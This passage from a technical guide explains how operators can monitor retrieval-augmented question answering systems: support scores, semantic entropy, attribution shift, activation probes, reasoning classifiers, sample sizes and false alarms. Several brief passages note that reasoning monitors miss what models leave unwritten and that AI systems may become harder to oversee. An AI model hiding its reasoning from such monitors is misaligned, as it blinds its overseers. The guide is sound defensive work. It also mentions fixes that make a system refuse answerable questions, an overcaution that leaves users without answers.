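Of Google's 53 answers to these questions, 33 were correct and almost certainly came from memory. The wrong ones might have come from a misread passage. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions are too few to rank its product against OpenAI's. Neither the researchers' employer nor the small sample explains the gap between those two products and Google's, which had explicit instructions to decline when the documents lacked an answer.

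### A monitoring routine

Companies evaluate their RAG systems mostly by hand, according to the interviews in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025). People can't read every answer, so a workable routine uses software for most of the checking and has people review what the software flags.

| When | What to run | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| On every answer | Support score, token probabilities, a count of cited sites, and a probe if the operator has the weights | Usually well under a second |
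| On a random sample each month | Value substitution, a run without passages, and a person reading the cited page | One or two extra answers and a few minutes of someone's time |
| After each change of model, prompt or index | A fixed set of questions, on the old and new versions | A few hundred answers or more |
| When a signal crosses its threshold | A person reviews the alarm using the stored record | Minutes to hours |

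The fixed set should contain questions that reveal where an answer came from. One version of the Eiffel Tower question could use passages that all give the false date 1893. Another could use a test index with no passage that gives the date, so that an answer of 1889 must come from memory. Running such a set costs little. For less than $900, Do Rosario and colleagues made about 16,000 calls to the products and the baseline model and collected 33,000 grades from three judge models.

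They also found faults in their own software before the main run. The classifier that recognised refusals had been failing without any warning, and its fallback would have counted every refusal as a wrong answer. An operator should test the monitoring code on a few known cases before trusting its charts.

Running the same questions on both versions makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose the old version answers 24 of 300 questions from memory and the new one 34 (invented figures). If each version had answered a different set of questions, the difference could easily be due to chance. But if both answered the same questions, and 12 moved from passages to memory while only 2 moved the other way, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time.

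A fixed set of test questions can't show how often real users encounter a fault, because they ask other questions. The set also becomes less useful if developers tune the system until it passes. Replacing part of the set every few months helps with both problems.

### Support scores

A support check is fast enough to run on every answer. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) compared several checks on 2,700 answers in which people had marked any text that the passages didn't support. A detector trained on such markings took 81 milliseconds per answer and had an AUROC of 0.864.

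The paper's own method runs a second language model on the passages, question and answer, then applies a probe to that model's activations. It reached 0.879 to 0.894 and took 60 to 198 milliseconds depending on the second model's size. Averaging the two methods' scores gave 0.924. Asking the second model whether the passages supported the answer did much worse, at 0.418 to 0.728.

Like VERITAS, this method reads the activations of a model that didn't write the answer, so it can't show where the answer came from. Support scores are more useful for noticing other changes. If they fall sharply the day after someone updates the index, the update has probably removed documents the system needs.

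The operator can also count how often answers cite each site. This takes almost no effort and would reveal a growing dependence on one source, as long as the answers cite the pages the model used.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

Another signal comes from asking the same question several times. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning and measure how evenly they are spread over the groups:

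H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of answers in group c. "1889" and "It was finished in 1889" go in the same group. If eight of ten answers give 1889 and two give 1887, H is 0.72 bits. If all ten give the same year, H is 0.

The method is meant to catch confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. It can't catch an error that the model repeats every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested it on both kinds of error with four models and two sets of questions. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 for errors that didn't. The low scores are almost true by definition, since an error that never varies has an entropy near zero. More worryingly, varying errors became rarer as models grew, while consistent ones did not. A probe that also used a second model's activations did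 better on consistent errors, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 when trained and tested on the same kind of question. Different models seldom repeat the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong.

Even on ordinary mixtures of errors, the extra answers may not be worth the extra computation. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on four models. With five samples per question, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.59 to 0.66 on question answering and 0.51 to 0.61 on RAG. Perplexity, which is computed from only the token probabilities of the original answer, had a higher average AUROC for every model on both tasks. These results may depend on the small number of samples and on GPT-4o-mini, which labelled the answers as right or wrong.

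Most successors to semantic entropy compare the samples differently but still need several of them, as a list in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) shows. One exception is a probe that estimates semantic entropy from the model's activations for a single answer. In the comparison by Li, Fang and colleagues, the probe beat semantic entropy on RAG for only one of the four models.

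*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that high entropy shows that a model is uncertain but not why. Low entropy doesn't show why a model gave its answer either. A model that stops using its passages and answers "1889" from memory may have zero entropy both before and after the change.

### Shifts in attribution scores

Attribution scores measure what affected an answer, so a change in their overall pattern is more direct evidence that the system's reasons have changed. *Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) defines explanation shift as the statistical distance between a model's attribution scores on old and new data.

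In their example, a model adds two numbers, the first spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. Later the two ranges swap. The sum has the same distribution as before, so a chart of the predictions looks unchanged. But measured against the original averages, the first number's mean contribution rises from 0 to 1 and the second's falls from 0 to −1.

One way to detect shifts in attribution scores automatically is to train a classifier to tell old scores from new ones. If its AUROC stays near 0.5, the classifier can't distinguish them, and there is no sign of a shift. If the AUROC rises, the classifier's weights show which inputs changed. In one test, two inputs each kept the same distribution but became correlated. Standard tests on each input found no shift, but the attribution scores had clearly changed.

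These experiments used tables of data, where every case has the same columns. In a RAG system, passage 2 is a different document for each question, so an operator can't compare its score from one question to the next. The operator would have to choose quantities that mean the same thing for every question, such as how much the answer's probability drops when all the passages are removed, the share of the total score that goes to the first passage, and the share that goes to the most frequently used site.

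A shift also isn't necessarily a fault. If more tourists ask about famous landmarks in summer, the model will need the passages for fewer of its answers, and their attribution scores will fall even though nobody has changed the system. Computing the scores on the fixed question set rules out a change in the questions as the cause. *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance* (2024) gives a useful test of whether a change in some input caused a loss of performance. If it did, changing that input back should restore performance.

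### Probes on live answers

An operator with access to the model's weights could run a probe on every answer, such as one trained to recognise answers from memory. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software for this, published by Khatri's company, Wrynx. A probe can run inline, where it can stop the answer before the next token, or alongside the model, where it adds no delay but by default loses some data if it falls behind. Running it alongside should be enough to track over weeks why the system answers as it does.

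*LatentAudit* (2026) reports checking RAG answers against their evidence in under a millisecond, using activations that the model had already computed. But a probe that reads these activations has to receive the same kind of numbers as in training, and a mismatch can occur without any error message. Khatri gives the example of vLLM, a program that many companies use to serve models. With Llama models, vLLM postpones one of the additions in each layer, so software that reads the obvious value gets only part of the activation.

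The evidence conflicts on whether numerical precision affects how well probes work. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that probes reading the prompt work equally well when the batch size or precision differs from that used in training. Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally used the wrong precision, which lowered AUROC by 0.02 to 0.16. Rechecking a probe on a few hundred labelled answers after any change to the servers would show whether the change affected it.

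The best evidence from production comes from Google, although it concerns requests for help with cyberattacks rather than the reasons for answers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) reports experiments that informed the probes Google now runs in Gemini. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every request, the weighted error rate was 2.04%. The selected probe had a rate of 2.64%, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. When the probe passed its least certain 8% of cases to Flash, the error rate fell below that of either alone, though the margins of error were wide. On ordinary short requests, the probe raised a false alarm 0.7% of the time.

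Simpler probes performed poorly on long prompts. A basic probe trained on short prompts missed 14% of harmful requests in short prompts and 99% in very long ones, while the selected probe missed 9% and 3%. RAG prompts can also be long, so an operator should test a probe on prompts as long as users' longest. Changes in subject matter can also be a problem. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) trained probes to detect wrong answers to trivia, mathematics and medical questions, and found that it is still difficult to make probes transfer reliably between very different datasets.

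*InterpDetect* (2025) comes closer to monitoring why a system answers as it does, because it computes separate scores for reliance on the context and reliance on memory. However, the scores can come from a different model than the one that wrote the answer, in which case they have the same weakness as a support score from a second model.

### Classifiers that read reasoning text

If the system writes reasoning before its answers, a classifier can count how often particular reasons appear in it. The classifier might flag reasoning that mentions a conflict between passages, or that relies on the model's memory over the retrieved text. If these flags became more common after a new release, the operator would have something specific to investigate.

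The classifier can find only what the model writes down, and models often omit what influenced them. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. Few flags are therefore weak evidence that the fault is rare.

Error rates from other systems may not carry over, so an operator has to measure them on its own system. The UK institute AISI offers a reasonable model. To count cheating attempts in its tests of AI systems, it revised an automatic monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cases people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. It reported the resulting counts as lower bounds.

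### How many answers to check

The monthly sample has to be large enough to reveal a change that matters. Suppose the share of unfaithful citations rises from 8% to 12%, and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level. The number of checked answers needed in each period is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. This gives

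n = 7.85 × (0.0736 + 0.1056) / 0.0016 ≈ 880

Detecting a rise from 8% to 16% would take about 255 sampled answers in each period, but detecting one from 8% to 10% would take about 3,200, so sampling quickly becomes impractical as the change gets smaller.

The operator also has to start with more than 880 answers, because value substitution doesn't work on all of them. If 20% of answers contain a number the test can swap, and a fifth of those tests are undecided, the operator needs 5,500 answers to get 880 results. These proportions are close to what Abbas and colleagues found on their less suitable benchmarks. Only the 1,100 answers with a usable number need a second run, so most of the extra work is finding them. The result applies only to answers with such a number.

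Frequent testing produces false alarms. An operator who tests five signals every week at the 5% level will make 260 comparisons a year and get about 13 significant results even if nothing changes. The operator can sensibly require a change to appear in two consecutive weeks, or use a stricter level and a larger sample.

### Why most alarms can be false

Random samples show how common a fault is, but finding the individual faulty answers requires a detector. Suppose a detector flags 80% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 answers.

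| Answers with the fault | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% | 1,760 | 390 | 82% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 0.5% | 40 | 498 | 7% |

When 2% of answers are faulty, sound answers outnumber faulty ones by 49 to 1, so three out of four alarms are false even though the detector is fairly good, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. That rate would have to fall to about 1.6% for half the alarms to be right.

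The first row is plausible. *K-FinHallu* (2026) reports on a deployed financial RAG service whose human assessors flagged errors in 960 of 2,265 answers. Experts examined 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed hallucinations in 224, which suggests a rate of about 21.9% of all answers. This estimate assumes that the 434 were typical of the flagged answers and that the unflagged answers contained no hallucinations. A detector would do well at that rate, but its alarms would become less reliable as the service improved. Rathmayr and colleagues saw a similar effect across models. Their probe's F1 score was 0.74 to 0.76 on all the answers, 35% of which were faulty, but about 0.40 on answers from the two models with a fault rate near 10%.

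A good AUROC doesn't guarantee useful alarms either. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested probes that predict unsafe actions by AI agents. One had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 unsafe cases when its threshold was set to allow 5% false alarms. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms, produced 18.7% and 20.0% on new data. Gao acknowledges that the sample of unsafe cases was small, but the problem is general because AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while an operator can use only those strict enough to keep false alarms rare.

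Gao also calculates how much data an operator needs to set a threshold. Suppose the operator sets it at the highest score among n sound answers. If more than 5% of all sound answers scored above that level, the chance of seeing none of them in the sample would be less than 0.95ⁿ. That bound drops below 5% at n = 59, so the operator needs at least 59 independent sound answers to promise a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. If the system runs the detector ten times during one long answer, a 5% false-alarm rate per check gives a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming the checks are independent.

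Reviewing 650 alarms at three minutes each takes about 32 hours. Running value substitution on the flagged answers first could remove many false alarms, much as the Gemini probe passes uncertain cases to a larger model. Reviewers should also read some answers that raised no alarm, because the detector missed 40 faults among them. About one in 234 of these answers is faulty, so a small sample will probably contain no faults.

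The alarm rate can rise because a fault has become more common or because false alarms have. When 2% of answers have the fault, the detector flags 6.5% of all answers. If the fault rises to 4%, it flags 8.0%. But it would also flag 8.0% if the fault stayed at 2% and the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 6.5%, perhaps because users had started asking longer questions. Only checking the flagged answers can distinguish the two cases.

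### When a signal weakens

Detectors can also get worse at finding faults. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to forecast how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. The tests of new models that Taylor and colleagues reported in December suggest this is already happening. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood.

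The December tests mostly concern agents, so they don't show how fast monitoring of ordinary question answering is getting worse. But the same models increasingly answer questions too, and an operator might not notice that monitoring has become less effective. If a new model writes down less of its reasoning and the share of faults that a classifier catches falls from 80% to 40%, the alarm rate drops from 6.5% to 5.7%, which looks like a small improvement.

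An operator can check whether each signal still catches faults by running a collection of known faults through it after every release. If a signal caught 80 of 100 known faults before a release and 60 after, the decline would be clear. The faults have to come from the new model, because old transcripts would show only that the signal still catches the old model's faults.

Using several signals helps if they fail for different reasons. Two classifiers that read the same reasoning text will both miss whatever the model leaves out, and two support checks may both overlook a wrong year. Value substitution has a narrow scope, but it still works if the model writes no reasoning, so it's probably the best test to keep running as models change.

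### When an alarm proves right

Suppose the June sample shows that 12% of citations are unfaithful, up from 8% in March, and reviewers confirm that the model is answering more questions from memory. The operator should first copy the full records of the affected answers before routine deletion removes them, and keep the March prompt and index. If the March model is still available, the operator should test it before running other tests, because its provider may withdraw it soon.

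The investigator should next try to reproduce the fault by rerunning the stored prompts several times. If it recurs, they should list every possible cause before testing the one they favour. Users may be asking about better-known subjects, the retriever may be returning worse passages, or someone may have changed the test itself. The fixed question set can rule out a change in users' questions. If the operator has changed both the prompt and the model since March, running the set on all four combinations of old and new versions separates their effects. The table shows invented counts of how many of 300 questions the system answered from memory, given the same passages each time.

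| | March model | June model |
|---|---|---|
| March prompt | 24 | 36 |
| June prompt | 25 | 37 |

Here the new model caused the rise, and the new prompt made almost no difference. If the rise had occurred only when the two were combined, changing either one might fix it.

The operator might then add a firmer instruction to rely on the passages. Testing it only on the questions whose answers raised the alarm would overstate its benefit. If each of those questions produces the fault in half of its runs, about half of them will pass a second run without any fix. The retest should include a control run without the new instruction and a fresh random sample about as large as the one that revealed the problem.

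The test of a fix should also cover what the fix could break. A system instructed to use only its retrieved passages may start refusing questions that it could answer. In pilot runs, Do Rosario and colleagues found that a third of the failures of CustomGPT.ai's product were refusals even though the retrieved text contained the answer. Once the fix passes, the failed questions should be added to the fixed set of test questions, and any published explanation of how the system works should be retested and given a new date.
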